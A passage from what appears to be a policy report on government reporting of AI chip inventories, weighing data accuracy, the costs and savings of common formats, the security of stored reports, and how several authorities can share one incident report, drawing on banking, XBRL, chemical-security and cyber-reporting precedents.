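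These are large gains for a single round, but the supervisors had advantages that a chip regulator wouldn't have. Banks had been filing Call Reports for generations, so they already knew what counted as a loan and where to find the figure. The reform mainly changed when and where the data were checked. The supervisors had also postponed the launch by a year to allow more testing.

The totals in a fraudulent report would add up too. Enloe State Bank in Texas failed in 2019, when it had about $37 million in assets, because its president and another senior officer had created and hidden fake loans for years. The federal deposit insurer expected to lose about $27 million. A fake loan adds to total loans exactly as a real one does, so software that checked only the arithmetic could not detect the fraud.

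The same limits would apply to a chip report (the entries here are invented):

| Entry | What is wrong | What would find it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity left blank | The firm missed a required field | A check before filing |
| Parent company: "not applicable" | The firm filled the box without answering | A check for placeholder text |
| Site power: 10,000,000 kilowatts | The firm entered watts | A range check |
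| Quantity: 32 | The firm counted racks instead of chips | The seller's report, or a comparison with site power |
| Quantity: 1,000 | The firm has secretly sold 60 of them | An inspector, or the buyer's report |

A chip regulator could use the filing software to deal with the problems in the first three rows, but those in the last two need a second source, however good the template is.

### How many rounds a new format needs

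The four schemes don't give a single estimate of how long it takes to get accurate data, because their starting points differed so much. Call Reports needed one reporting round, since only the checking was new. The DORA register had a trial round and a compulsory round, and supervisors still expected dummy codes in the next one. Derivatives reporting took about ten years and required a new set of identifiers.

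A chip inventory would probably come closest to the DORA register. The format would be new and firms would depend on others for some of the codes, but they would report stock on a given date rather than a stream of trades. A cautious regulator would plan for one trial and two compulsory rounds before it relied on totals for anything as precise as a limit on chips in one country. The first totals it would rely on would come in the third compulsory report, 18 months after the trial, if firms reported every six months and the regulator had six months after the trial to fix the template. It could use the figures sooner for rough questions, such as which ten companies hold the most chips. Matching customers across cloud providers would take longer, because every provider would need to use the same customer codes.

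The DORA trial suggests that a rehearsal is most useful for finding mistakes in the regulator's rules while they are still easy to correct. It also gives firms practice, but this helps only if the templates and tools stay much the same afterwards. Results from volunteers are likely to overstate how well firms in general would do, since struggling firms have less reason to take part.

The DORA trial tested the registers only with automatic checks, so it couldn't establish how many entries were true. A trial for chips could establish this if the regulator asked ten operators to file, then sent someone to each site to count the racks and compare serial numbers with the sellers' records. If two of the ten had counted racks as chips, the regulator would know which instruction to rewrite before a few hundred other firms made the same mistake.

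## Whether common formats save more than they cost

The third premise of the case for a common format is that it saves more than it costs. Trials, site visits and rewritten instructions cost money, and firms have to do a lot of work before they can file anything. Good figures exist for part of what firms pay. The figures for what they save are much weaker, because most are forecasts and the rest rely on estimates of how long the work would have taken without the format.

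A firm's first cost is *mapping*, which means matching its own records to the fields in the template. Suppose a cloud company's stock system lists servers, but the template requires each chip's serial number and owner. The company has to find the missing serial numbers, decide who counts as the owner of a leased chip and write software to copy the data into the template. It then pays to train staff, check each filing before submission and make changes whenever the regulator revises the template. The regulator pays to build and test its own system, write instructions and answer questions. Customers and suppliers also pay a little if they have to buy a company code and renew it every year.

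With a common format, a firm that reports to several authorities can compile its facts once, and officials should send fewer queries about what its entries mean. A new firm can buy software that already produces the report instead of designing its own. Officials can analyse the files sooner even if theirs is the only authority that uses the format, but a firm may save very little until several authorities accept it.

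### What American companies paid to tag their accounts

The best-measured case is a rule from the SEC, the American stock-market regulator, which in 2009 began requiring listed companies to tag their accounts in XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language). If a company reports revenue of $4.2 million, a machine-readable tag marks the number as revenue, in US dollars, for the year to 31 December. An analyst can then collect the revenue of thousands of companies without opening their reports.

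The largest companies started filing in XBRL in 2009 and the smallest in 2011. For years they filed the tagged copy alongside the ordinary document, so the rule added work without removing any. XBRL is therefore good evidence of what a format costs, but not of how much firms save when one report replaces several.

XBRL US, which promotes the standard, and the AICPA, an American accountants' body, asked 14 filing agents what they charged 1,299 small listed companies, about a third of the total (XBRL US, 2014). AICPA (2018) describes a second survey, which covered 2017 prices. The medians come from Accounting Today's *AICPA sees 45% drop in XBRL costs for small reporting companies*.

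| Annual price of full outsourcing (measured) | 2014 survey | 2017 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | 1,299 | 1,032 |
| Average | $10,000 | $5,476 |
| Median | $8,000 | $2,500 |
| Share paying more than $10,000 | 31% | 13% |
| Highest | No more than $50,000 | $51,500 |

The typical small company's bill fell by more than two-thirds in three years. Competition and better software probably explain much of this, though the two surveys may have covered different companies. The highest bill didn't fall at all. XBRL US found that companies paid more when their filings were complex, and reporting would probably cost more for a data centre with 40 tenants and several owners for the same reason.

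These prices also leave out the time a company's own accountants spent checking the agent's work. In the early years, companies were not convinced that XBRL was worth the cost. That was still finance executives' main concern about it in a 2013 survey, according to CFA Institute's *The Cost of Structured Data* (2017).

The accounting researchers Hui Du, Miklos Vasarhelyi and Xiaochuan Zheng examined 4,532 early filings that contained 4,260 errors, and found that companies made fewer errors as they gained experience. Errors also became less common with practice in the European schemes.

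### Who gained from the tagged accounts

People did use the XBRL files. In 2018, Congress was considering a bill to exempt smaller companies from the XBRL requirement. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals that opposed weakening the requirement, studied accesses to the filings of 880 companies that the bill would affect. *Structured data benefits to small companies* (2018) reported that 61% of those accesses were to XBRL files. But an access may be an investor studying one company or a program downloading everything, and the monetary value of either is unknown.

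Investors did not benefit equally. *Initial Evidence on the Market Impact of the XBRL Mandate* (Blankespoor, Miller and White, 2014) compared changes in trading at companies that had to use XBRL with changes at companies that didn't yet have to. It looked at the bid-ask spread, the gap between the price at which investors can buy a share and the lower price at which they can sell it. Dealers widen this gap when they fear that a trader knows more than they do.

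In the first year, bid-ask spreads around annual reports widened at the companies that used XBRL. Trading also fell, especially in small trades. A likely explanation is that large investors had the staff and software to exploit the new files and small investors didn't, so the gap in knowledge between them grew. The effects may have weakened somewhat in later years.

Other early studies disagree. *The effect of first wave mandatory XBRL reporting* covers 428 of the first companies to comply and reports less volatile share prices and less information asymmetry. *Do XBRL filings enhance informational efficiency* (2014) reports that investors responded more promptly to good news but overreacted to bad news, and it contains only limited evidence that small investors gained. Its sample period overlapped with the financial crisis, so it is hard to separate the file format's effect on share prices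 from other influences.

Chip reports would go to officials, not to the stock market, so none of these effects would carry over directly, but the explanation for the wider spreads might still apply. If five governments received the same chip files, one with a team of data analysts would learn much more from them than one with a single export-control officer.

Having to tag their footnotes in detail also led companies to put more information in them, as Blankespoor found in *The Impact of Information Processing Costs on Firm Disclosure Choice*. The increase was often greater where the details mattered more to readers.

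The SEC benefited too. According to GAO's *Regulatory Reporting Reform* (2026), the SEC told Congress that its enforcement staff had used machine-readable data in cases against six public companies and several people over several years, and that the violations would otherwise have been much harder to find. The SEC also cited studies in which companies' audit fees fell. Nobody has totaled these benefits in dollars and compared them with what thousands of companies paid their agents.

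### Promised and measured savings in Australia and the Netherlands

*Standard Business Reporting* (SBR) is a more ambitious use of the same technology. Several government agencies agree on one dictionary of terms, and a company's accounting software uses it to prepare reports for all of them. Since one report can replace several, SBR is a better test of whether firms save money than the SEC's rule is.

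Laycock and Tothill, who worked on Australia's programme, report in *Whole-of-government benefits framework* that its 2007 business case promised businesses savings of A$795 million a year by 2013–14. In 2012 the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisers, lowered the estimate of potential savings to A$500 million. It assumed that governments would save only A$10 million, so nearly all of the expected benefit would go to businesses.

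Software makers received Australia's Standard Business Reporting (SBR) format in 2010. In 2012 the Australian Taxation Office acknowledged that the benefits were largely potential and that few businesses used the system. One of its assistant commissioners later admitted that "not very much happened" between 2010 and 2014, according to iTnews' *Tax office claims $1 billion in savings from SBR*. Perdana, Robb and colleagues called SBR a "box office flop" in the title of a 2018 paper. For *Standard Business Reporting: Short term pain for long term gain?*, Evans, Tran Nam and Zakowska interviewed agencies, software developers and accountants and surveyed businesses. They concluded that the government had overstated the savings, and that take-up was low mainly because businesses and their accountants had barely heard of the system.

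Then the numbers rose quickly:

| Saving per year | Period | Source | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A$795 million | By 2013–14 | Business case, 2007 | Forecast |
| A$500 million | Potential | Productivity Commission, 2012 | Revised forecast |
| A$400 million | 2014–15 | Tax office, audited by Deloitte Access Economics | Estimate after the event |
| A$1.1 billion | 2015–16 | Tax office, before validation | Provisional estimate |
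| A$1.2 billion | 2015–16 | Tax office's annual report | Estimate after the event |

The last figure is 50% above the original promise. It comes from Nitchman (2016), in *UPDATE*, on the website of the body that promotes XBRL. The critics and the tax office may both be right, because the promise was for 2013–14 and the large savings came later.

However, even the later figures are estimates, unlike an agent's invoice. In 2014–15 businesses and agencies sent 15 million transactions through the system, so A$400 million in savings works out at about A$27 each. If labour costs A$50 an hour, that is 32 minutes saved per transaction. This is plausible if a clerk used to retype a paper form, but time saved is much harder to audit than the number of transactions. Laycock and Tothill explain that the programme had only a partial pre-launch baseline and planned to fill the gaps with old survey answers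 and figures from other countries. Better evidence may come from the Productivity Commission's *Business reporting requirements*, a new inquiry that asked for initial submissions by September 2026.

A regulator that wants to know whether its chip format saves money should measure how long reporting takes before introducing the format. Asking 20 operators how many hours they spent on their last report would be enough for a rough baseline.

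The Dutch programme started earlier, in 2004. Pryde and Turner, who head two organisations that promote XBRL, write in *Standard Business Reporting* (2023) that it was voluntary until the tax authority made it compulsory in 2014. Use then grew substantially, to 54 million reports in 2023. Pryde and Turner don't give a measured saving in euros.

Entry-level accounting software for a small Dutch business costs €20 to €30 a month, including XBRL reporting. About 100 software companies compete to help businesses file their sales-tax returns, so a new business pays almost nothing for the format. Chip reporting would have perhaps a few hundred filers, too few to support 100 software companies, so operators would probably pay more unless a regulator supplied the software.

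Supporters of SBR often cite the number of definitions it removed. According to GAO, which takes its Dutch figures from a paper by the Data Foundation and the consultancy PwC, the Netherlands went from about 200,000 data elements to 4,500 in roughly a decade. Australia went from 35,000 to 7,000. These reductions were counted rather than forecast, but they don't measure savings. For example, a bakery that used only 60 of the 200,000 elements would save nothing from the removal of those it never used.

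Agencies also had fewer data elements in common than the Dutch total suggests. Pryde and Turner say that most agencies had their own way of reporting, so they shared only basic elements such as a company's name and address. Harmonising the rest was harder than expected. But the education and social housing authorities could reuse parts of the annual reports that businesses already filed with the business registrar.

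For chips, a shared dictionary would probably begin with the site, owner, part number and quantity, which are also the fields firms would otherwise retype most often.

### Forecasts for European banks

European banks report similar figures to supervisors, central banks and statisticians. The European Banking Authority's *Study of the Cost of Compliance with Supervisory Reporting Requirements* (2021) recommended changes that, according to the EBA, could together cut banks' reporting costs by up to 15–24%. Small and simple banks could save up to €188–288 million.

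These are forecasts, and they depend on the authorities carrying out the recommendations. Part of the aim was also to make demands more proportionate by asking less of small banks. A bank saves money when it no longer has to file a table, whatever the table's format was. Dropping an unnecessary field is also the cheapest improvement a chip regulator can make, and it needs no software.

The European Central Bank (ECB) has a plan closer to a common format, the Integrated Reporting Framework, which would combine the statistical reports that euro-area banks now file separately. The ECB asked banks and other respondents to weigh the benefits and costs in its *Cost-benefit assessment on the Integrated Reporting Framework* (2021). Most banks believed that the benefits would outweigh the costs, according to Disruption Banking's *ECB moves towards harmonising statistical reporting to ease burden for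 banks*. That is a useful sign, since banks pay for the change, but they gave their views before anyone had used the system.

In their detailed answers, respondents strongly supported giving banks the validation rules, according to the ECB's *Cost-benefit assessment on the Integrated Reporting Framework* (2022). American supervisors did this for Call Reports in 2005, with good results. Respondents also wanted the framework to keep up with changes in the EBA's templates but expected this to be expensive, according to the ECB's *Complementary cost-benefit assessment on the Integrated Reporting Framework* (2024). When several authorities' reports share a common format, a change by one authority can force a firm to retest all of those reports.

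According to Grant Thornton's *Towards better banking*, the ECB hopes to have the framework fully in place by the end of 2029, so nobody will be able to measure the savings before then.

### An American law without a cost estimate

The Financial Data Transparency Act of December 2022 required American financial regulators to agree on common data standards. Together, the regulators run more than 500 collections of information, according to GAO. They missed their December 2024 deadline and published a joint rule in June 2026. The rule took effect on 1 October but doesn't change any reporting requirement until an agency takes further action, according to the SEC's notice on the rule (2026).

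The rule sets seven common identifiers, including the legal entity identifier (LEI) for companies and standard codes for dates, countries and currencies. The agencies left out a common code for financial instruments, a shared dictionary and a required file format, according to *FACT SHEET* (2026) from the Data Foundation, which campaigned for the law. Each agency may also adopt standards that aren't in the joint rule, and the Data Foundation worries that this will let the agencies' standards diverge again.

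Several commenters asked for a cost-benefit analysis. The agencies refused, explaining in the Federal Register's *Financial Data Transparency Act Joint Data Standards* (2026) that they couldn't estimate the effect of an identifier before anyone had decided which forms would use it and whether firms would have to fill it in. That is reasonable, but it means that nine agencies chose their standards without forecasting or measuring the savings.

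None of the financial agencies had proposed its own rule by 9 June 2026, and they have until 2028 to finish. An adviser to the agencies said in FedScoop's *After financial agencies' 'Herculean effort' on joint data standards, the wait begins* that some might "drag their heels and do nothing for a while". Some specialists GAO interviewed thought full implementation could take a decade or more.

Small towns that issue bonds are among the most worried. Their representatives told GAO that the towns might have to pay for LEIs, new systems and extra staff. The representatives expected the high initial cost to fall over time, but said many of their members would struggle to pay it.

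### When a chip report would pay for itself

A firm's result depends on four amounts: the set-up cost, the yearly upkeep, the saving per report and the number of reports it files. If each authority wants the same number of reports:

yearly gain = authorities × reports a year × saving per report − upkeep

years to break even = set-up cost ÷ yearly gain

All but one of the figures in this example are invented. The example compares a common format with a system in which each authority requires the same facts on its own form. If there would otherwise be no reporting, the whole cost is extra.

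A large cloud firm with 500,000 chips at dozens of sites spends $600,000 on mapping and software and $60,000 a year on upkeep. It reports twice a year, and the format saves it $40,000 of staff time per report. A small operator with 1,000 chips at one site spends $15,000 on set-up and saves $1,000 per report. Its upkeep is $2,500 a year, the median price that small American companies paid for XBRL filing in 2017.

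| | Large firm, four authorities | Large firm, one authority | Small operator, one authority | Small operator, one authority, free software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up cost | $600,000 | $600,000 | $15,000 | $4,000 |
| Yearly saving on reports | $320,000 | $80,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Yearly upkeep | $60,000 | $60,000 | $2,500 | $500 |
| Yearly gain | $260,000 | $20,000 | −$500 | $1,500 |
| Years to break even | 2.3 | 30 | Never | 2.7 |
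| Result after five years | +$700,000 | −$500,000 | −$17,500 | +$3,500 |
| Result if the rule ends after two years | −$80,000 | −$560,000 | −$16,000 | −$1,000 |

The number of authorities matters more than the size of the firm. The large firm recovers its money in a little over two years with four authorities, but would take 30 years with one. With only one authority, the small operator never recovers its money unless the regulator gives it software.

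Free software moves the cost to the taxpayer. If the regulator spends $3 million on its system and the software, that is $10,000 per firm across 300 firms, but $200,000 per firm across the 15 that BIS expected to cover in 2024. Budgets can also grow, as the Consolidated Audit Trail's did.

The main benefit may come from clearer definitions rather than clerical savings. In the earlier example of a tenant's 300 chips, clarifying one ambiguous definition saved Firm B $14,000, enough to cover nearly all of the small operator's set-up cost. A format that only rearranges the columns, leaving ambiguous definitions unchanged, would not provide this benefit.

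The costs are also small compared with the price of the hardware. At 2025 prices, 1,000 H100s cost about $31 million, so the small operator's set-up cost is about 0.05% of what it spent on chips. It pays $15 per chip while the large firm pays $1.20, but a company that can afford 1,000 H100s has a much weaker case for an exemption than a town that issues a bond every few years.

Withdrawing the rule changes the result more than any reasonable error in the other figures. If the rule ends after two years, even the large firm with four authorities loses $80,000. BIS's guidelines for approved data centres were formally in effect for less than two years, so firms have good reason to be wary. A major revision is less serious. If it costs the large firm another $200,000, the firm breaks even after 3.1 years instead of 2.3.

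A firm loses less if it can reuse more of its work. If $200,000 of the large firm's set-up cost paid for recording serial numbers, part numbers and customers' ultimate parents, and the next rule requires the same information, the $80,000 loss becomes a $120,000 gain. A firm that doubts a rule will last should spend first on these records, and wait until the filing date is close to pay for software that puts them in one regulator's template.

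## Whether the reported data can be held safely

The fourth premise of the case for a common format is that governments and firms can hold the reports safely. Suppose a regulator joins the three kinds of record by site code. One line of the combined file might read (the entries are invented):

> Site JKT-1, Jakarta | 1,000 H100s | customer C-0412: 90% of capacity | guard patrol: weekdays only | former staff's accounts closed on time: 190 of 200

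A competitor that worked out which company C-0412 is would learn how much computing power that rival rents. A thief would care more that the site holds $31 million worth of chips and has no weekend patrol. A hostile state that wants to steal an AI model could use the whole line, including the hint that the site is sometimes slow to revoke former staff's access.

A firm already knows what chips and security each of its sites has. The danger comes from collecting these details for every site in a standard format. Someone who stole 300 site records could within seconds list every site in them with more than $10 million of chips and no weekend patrol. A regulator would want to run the same search to decide where to send inspectors, so making the file less useful to a thief would also make it somewhat less useful to the regulator.

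Collecting all the records in one place probably creates more risk than the common format does. The format gives a thief clearer definitions, but if the 300 firms had described their security in their own words, a thief could still use a language model to turn the descriptions into a table in an afternoon. Comparing them would once have taken weeks.

### A break-in at the chemical security programme

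The closest precedent is the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), an American programme to keep dangerous chemicals away from terrorists. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran it, and companies declared their chemicals through a single online tool. CISA screened more than 40,000 facilities and classed 3,200 as high-risk, according to HS Today's *CFATS Expiration*, an article written from inside the agency. The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) explains that these high-risk facilities needed an approved security plan that met 18 performance standards.

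The tool held four main sets of data, which CISA describes in CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*:

| Data set | Contents | Closest chip record |
|---|---|---|
| Screening survey | Facility's name and address; amount of each chemical and how it was stored | Accelerator inventory |
| Vulnerability assessment | Physical and digital security features, and where they were | Control statements |
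| Site security plan | Fences, locks, alarms and digital controls; how the facility dealt with its weaknesses | Control statements |
| Staff vetting | Names, dates of birth and sometimes passport numbers | Staff vetting records and door logs |

Apart from customer data, this is close to what BIS wanted to know about approved data centres in January 2025.

Congress let the programme's legal authority lapse on 28 July 2023. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but the extension failed largely because one senator objected, and the programme has not resumed, according to CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection*. After the lapse, facilities no longer had to report anything, but their old reports stayed in the tool. An intruder broke into part of the system between 23 and 26 January 2024.

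CISA took the tool offline and investigated. CISA had encrypted the files, and it found no evidence that the intruder had taken any data or got further into the system. It still warned facilities that the intruder might have had access to all four data sets.

The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent, was less reassuring in an April 2024 notice to Congress, which Senator Charles Grassley (2025) attached to a letter asking for more answers. The department called the tool "antiquated" and admitted CISA could see too little of what happened inside it to "disprove access or exfiltration with a high degree of confidence". CISA had also found copies of the encryption keys in the same environment, although it believed the intruder could not have seen them. The lack of evidence of theft is therefore only moderately reassuring. CISA had not identified the intruder when the department wrote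 the notice.

The department thought much of the information about facilities might already be public. The vetting data generally wasn't, and it covered 506,191 people. The department rated the risk to them as moderate. CISA had never been allowed to collect their addresses, which protected them a little but meant that CISA had to ask the facilities to pass on the warning.

CISA's letter to facilities was dated 20 June, nearly five months after the break-in (CISA, 2024). A data centre's operator would want to know within days that somebody might have seen its guard schedule, so that it could change the schedule. A chip regulator could promise to warn firms of a suspected breach within, say, 72 hours, even if it did not yet know what the intruder had seen.

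After the programme's authority lapsed, the data CISA held became less useful to it as they went out of date, but the names and dates of birth in them stayed just as useful to criminals. Stopping collection also meant that CISA no longer knew which new facilities held dangerous chemicals. By its own estimate, in the first four months at least 180 more facilities acquired chemicals that should have had closer protection. Before the lapse, CISA had inspected about 160 sites a month and found security gaps at more than a third of them.

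BIS has abandoned one reporting scheme and replaced another since 2024, so a chip rule should specify what happens to the files if the rule ends. Lists of serial numbers should be kept, because they can help trace a stolen chip that reappears years later. Guard schedules and staff names are of little use for tracing and could be deleted first.

### Real figures in test filings

Nobody has shown that anyone used the chemical data. The use was easier to trace in a case at the SEC. Companies file reports through the SEC's EDGAR system, and they can send a test file first to check that it will accept the filing. Some companies put their real, unpublished earnings in these test files.

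In 2016 hackers gained access to unpublished company filings, and they stole thousands in all, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Ukrainian Nationals Indicted in Computer Hacking and Securities Fraud Scheme*. The SEC (2019) alleged that traders then traded shares before at least 157 earnings announcements and made at least $4.1 million, or about $26,000 per announcement.

The SEC detected the intrusion in 2016 but learned of the possible trading only in August 2017, according to its chairman's statement, quoted in Kimpel's *Making Sense of the SEC Data Breach* (2017). One SEC commissioner did not hear about the intrusion until that year, according to Piwowar's *Statement on Cybersecurity* (2017).

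A regulator that tests a new chip format faces the same temptation to use real data. Real data make the test better, and a trial that checks reports against the racks needs them. But a trial system often has weaker protection than the finished one. The regulator could test the software with invented data and protect the few real reports as carefully as compulsory ones.

Misuse of chip data would also be harder to detect. The SEC's investigators could look for suspicious trades, but a cloud company that learned of a rival's expansion could order more chips or cut its prices without anyone else knowing why.

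### What companies have asked for

In its 2024 Federal Register proposal for quarterly notices, BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked how to collect and store it. BIS planned to rely on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which forbids officials from publishing or disclosing the information unless the President decides that withholding it is contrary to the national defence.

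Three trade associations wanted more than that. CCIA (2024), which represents computer and internet companies, asked BIS to explain in the rule how it would secure the data, collect only what it needed, and state explicitly that the reports were exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for secure storage and the same exemption. CCIA and SIIA, the software industry's association, objected to sending the reports by email. SIIA's *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) explains that encrypting an attachment and emailing the password separately gives little protection once somebody has access to the inbox.

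SIIA cited recent breaches of government-held data and wanted BIS to keep the reports in an isolated system with strict access controls. As a possible model, it suggested a portal run by CISA, less than four months after CISA had written to the chemical facilities. (That portal collects software makers' security statements and may be much better protected than the old chemical tool.)

None of the three opposed collecting the data on the grounds that BIS could not hold them safely. All three asked for less frequent reports, mainly because of the workload, but fewer reports would also have left BIS with fewer files to protect. SIIA's request for strict limits on the data collected conflicts with its request for more open-ended answers to some questions, because a firm that explains its security in an open text box may well disclose more than BIS needs.

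In Malaysia, the concern in November 2026 was customer confidentiality, which most data centre operators have promised their clients. The analyst Royce Tan wanted a secure reporting system that would identify the affected facilities without exposing commercially sensitive information, according to The Straits Times. The trade minister narrowed the planned disclosure to chips under US export controls, so it would not cover other chips. But the ministry was already gathering customer information, and the government did not expect to bring its data centre bill to Parliament until 2027.

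### Secrecy rules

A legal ban on disclosing the reported data hardly limits a regulator's own work, since its staff can still use everything they receive. It limits outsiders more, because researchers can't check the regulator's conclusions, and even a national total may have to stay secret if one company owns most of the country's chips. The ban also doesn't protect the data from hackers.

Legal protection for reported data can expire. Under American chemicals law, many claims of business confidentiality last ten years, and the first began to expire in June 2026 unless companies justified them again, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Recent Federal Developments For March 2026*. Ten years would be long enough to protect a list of chips, most of which will be obsolete by then, but it may be too short for security details, because the building and its alarm system may still be in use.

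The OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, has a more detailed system that sorts confidential information into three classes (OPCW 2017). "Restricted" information could do some harm if it leaked, "protected" information could do substantial damage, and "highly protected" information would do serious damage. The highest class includes plans of the site, lists of customers and the quantities sold to each.

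The country that supplies the information chooses its confidentiality class, and the OPCW can't lower it without the country's written consent, so a cautious government has good reason to choose the highest. That choice slows the regulator's analysis, because staff may see a confidential file only if their work requires it, and an official who notices an odd figure may need permission to compare it with another file.

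The classes also offer less protection than they seem to, because they set rules for how people handle a document but don't stop treaty members from receiving the declarations they need to check on one another. If a global chip registry shared declarations in the same way, rival governments could read about each other's data centres.

### Less revealing files

Regulators can also make the files less useful to a thief. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* requires staff to store information in a form that doesn't directly identify the facility, to the extent that effective inspection allows. A chip regulator could do this by replacing each address with a region and a code.

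Reporting only the region where chips are held works poorly for the largest sites. If a region has only one data centre with 100,000 chips, anyone who knows the industry can work out which it is. Reporting by region also makes the figures harder to check. Suppose that one site is missing 60 chips and another in the same region has 60 that its owner bought second-hand and never declared. The regional total will look correct. A regulator that accepts vaguer locations should therefore insist on serial numbers, which would show that the undeclared chips are not the missing ones.

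Separate storage keeps the addresses but puts the inventories, customer summaries and security statements in different systems, with different site codes in each. The table that links the codes is stored elsewhere. A thief who breaks into one system might learn that site 4417 has no weekend patrol, but not where the site is or what it contains. But an official who wants to know whether the most valuable sites have enough guards must first get permission to link two systems. A day's delay could matter a lot if a shipment is about to leave, though it would hardly matter for a planned inspection.

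Access controls do not adequately separate applications that share an environment. CISA had extra access controls between the applications in its chemical tool, but it had to warn facilities about all the applications because they ran in one environment.

### Records that stay with the firm

If inspectors read sensitive documents on site, the regulator has no copies to lose. In most OPCW inspections, a plant may keep its site plans and customer lists on the premises for inspectors to read there. The IAEA has a similar rule for nuclear plants. According to Fischer, Szasz and Goldblat, a country can require the agency to study a sensitive plant's design on the country's own premises instead of sending it to Vienna. The country can also ask for a "black box" around a commercially sensitive part of the plant, and routine inspections normally exclude that part.

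A black box in a data centre would hide how a developer has arranged its machines, but an inspector could no longer choose 50 serial numbers at random and ask to see the chips. If the firm had secretly sold 60 of its 1,000 chips, the inspector would have to discover this from records of what enters and leaves the box.

If the documents stay at each company, officials can't search them all at once, but a thief would have to break into 300 companies instead of one agency to steal them all. But some of those companies will be easier to break into than the agency.

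Records can spread even if the government never holds them. Under BIS's November 2026 rule, a data centre that buys from three server makers may have to give all three details of its customers, and some of those server makers may also supply its competitors. Sending the details to a well-protected government portal instead could be safer.

For chips, the best compromise is probably to store each type of record differently. Inventories are worth filing centrally, because officials need to compare them with sellers' reports and the location of a large data centre is rarely much of a secret. Usage summaries can go in a separate system under customer codes. Detailed security statements can stay on site, with only the date and result of the outside assessment going to the regulator. The regulator then couldn't search its records for valuable sites that have no weekend patrol, and would have to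 rely on the assessors to report them.

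## When several authorities want the same information

So far, each regulator has been free to design its own template. Chip suppliers already face American reporting rules, and Malaysia is planning a law, so the case for a common format also depends on several authorities accepting the same one. The best evidence on whether they will comes from the reporting of cyber incidents. One break-in can concern a security agency, a financial supervisor, a privacy regulator and the company's shareholders, and governments have spent years trying to reconcile the resulting reporting requirements.

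### Four ways to share a report

Authorities can "accept one format" in several ways. They can use a *single form*, which a firm fills in once and sends to all of them. They can agree on a *shared core* of fields and each add their own. Under *mutual recognition*, each authority keeps its own form but accepts a report the firm has already filed with another authority. With a *single filing portal*, the firm sends everything to one address, though the forms may still differ.

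Suppose four authorities each ask 40 questions about an incident. All four ask the same 25, and each asks 15 that no other authority does (the numbers are invented).

| Arrangement | Answers the firm writes | What the authorities lose |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate forms | 160 | Nothing |
| Single form with only the common questions | 25 | Each loses its own 15 |
| Shared core with local additions | 85 | Nothing |
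| Mutual recognition | 40 | Three of the four lose their own 15 |
| Portal in front of four separate forms | 160 | Nothing |

A portal can copy the 25 common answers from one form to the next, which would cut the firm's work to 85 answers. This works only if the authorities mean the same thing by each common question, so they have to agree on a shared core of questions first.

### The American attempt to merge 52 requirements

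In September 2023 the Department of Homeland Security sent Congress a report on overlapping federal rules. It counted 52 requirements to report cyber incidents, 45 of them already in force, according to the law firm Wiley's *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting* (2023). They came from 22 agencies. Some communications companies had to report the same incident twice to a single agency, the Federal Communications Commission.

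According to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2024), the requirements differ mainly in what counts as an incident, when the report is due, what it contains and how the company sends it. One rule may apply to a "substantial loss" and another to a "serious impact", and agencies disagree about whether to count an event that a company is still investigating. Deadlines ranged from one hour to 60 days.

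Some of these differences have good reasons. In its 2024 proposal for a new reporting rule, CISA, the cybersecurity agency, explains that rules about national or economic security tend to have shorter deadlines than rules about privacy, and nearly always require a report to a federal agency. Privacy rules often require the firm to tell the people affected. An agency that wants to warn other companies about an attack needs to hear quickly, even if the report is incomplete, whereas a patient whose medical records have leaked is better served by a later, accurate letter.

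The department recommended that agencies adopt a model definition of an incident, a model form and a model deadline of 72 hours. Firms might have to report sooner if an incident disrupted a nationally critical function, and could have longer if it exposed personal data without affecting the business.

CISA, part of the same department, had an early chance to use the model. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) required it to write a rule under which companies in 16 sectors, from dams to information technology, would report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA published its proposal less than seven months after the department's report. It used the model definition and form only "to the extent practicable" and where they suited its own legal powers.

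The model definition covers an incident that "could reasonably lead to" serious harm, while CISA's proposed definition covers one that does lead to it. If a data centre catches an intruder who was about to shut down the cooling, the model would probably require a report and CISA's rule might not. One department produced both definitions within a year, and two governments will probably find it even harder to use the same one.

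### An exception that nobody could yet use

CIRCIA also provides for mutual recognition. A company need not report to CISA if the law already requires it to give another federal agency substantially similar information within a substantially similar timeframe, and that agency and CISA have agreed to share reports. CISA did not plan to define "substantially similar" information. According to JD Supra's *CISA Posts Notice of Proposed Rulemaking Under CIRCIA*, CISA would consider whether the other agency's information served the same purpose and allowed the same analysis.

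That is a sensible test, but a company can't apply it alone, because it depends on what CISA's analysts do with the answers. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) points out that the proposal named no existing requirement that would qualify. At public meetings in June 2026, companies asked CISA to align its rule with health-privacy and stock-market rules, among others. CISA promised to coordinate with other agencies but did not commit to revisiting the test.

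Defence contractors look like the easiest case. About 72,000 contractors and subcontractors that CISA's rule would cover already report incidents to the Defense Department, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), and Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* gives their deadline as 72 hours, the same as CISA's. The two agencies would still need to agree that the reports' contents were similar enough and sign a sharing agreement. Listed companies are a harder case because the SEC requires them to publish a notice within four business days of deciding that an incident matters to investors. That deadline starts at a different moment from CISA's, and attackers can read the notice.

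CIRCIA also requires any federal agency that receives an incident report to pass it to CISA within 24 hours. Without a sharing agreement, CISA could receive the same facts twice, from the firm and from the other agency. When GAO reported in 2024, agencies were still sharing these reports by hand, and CISA had no budget for an automatic system.

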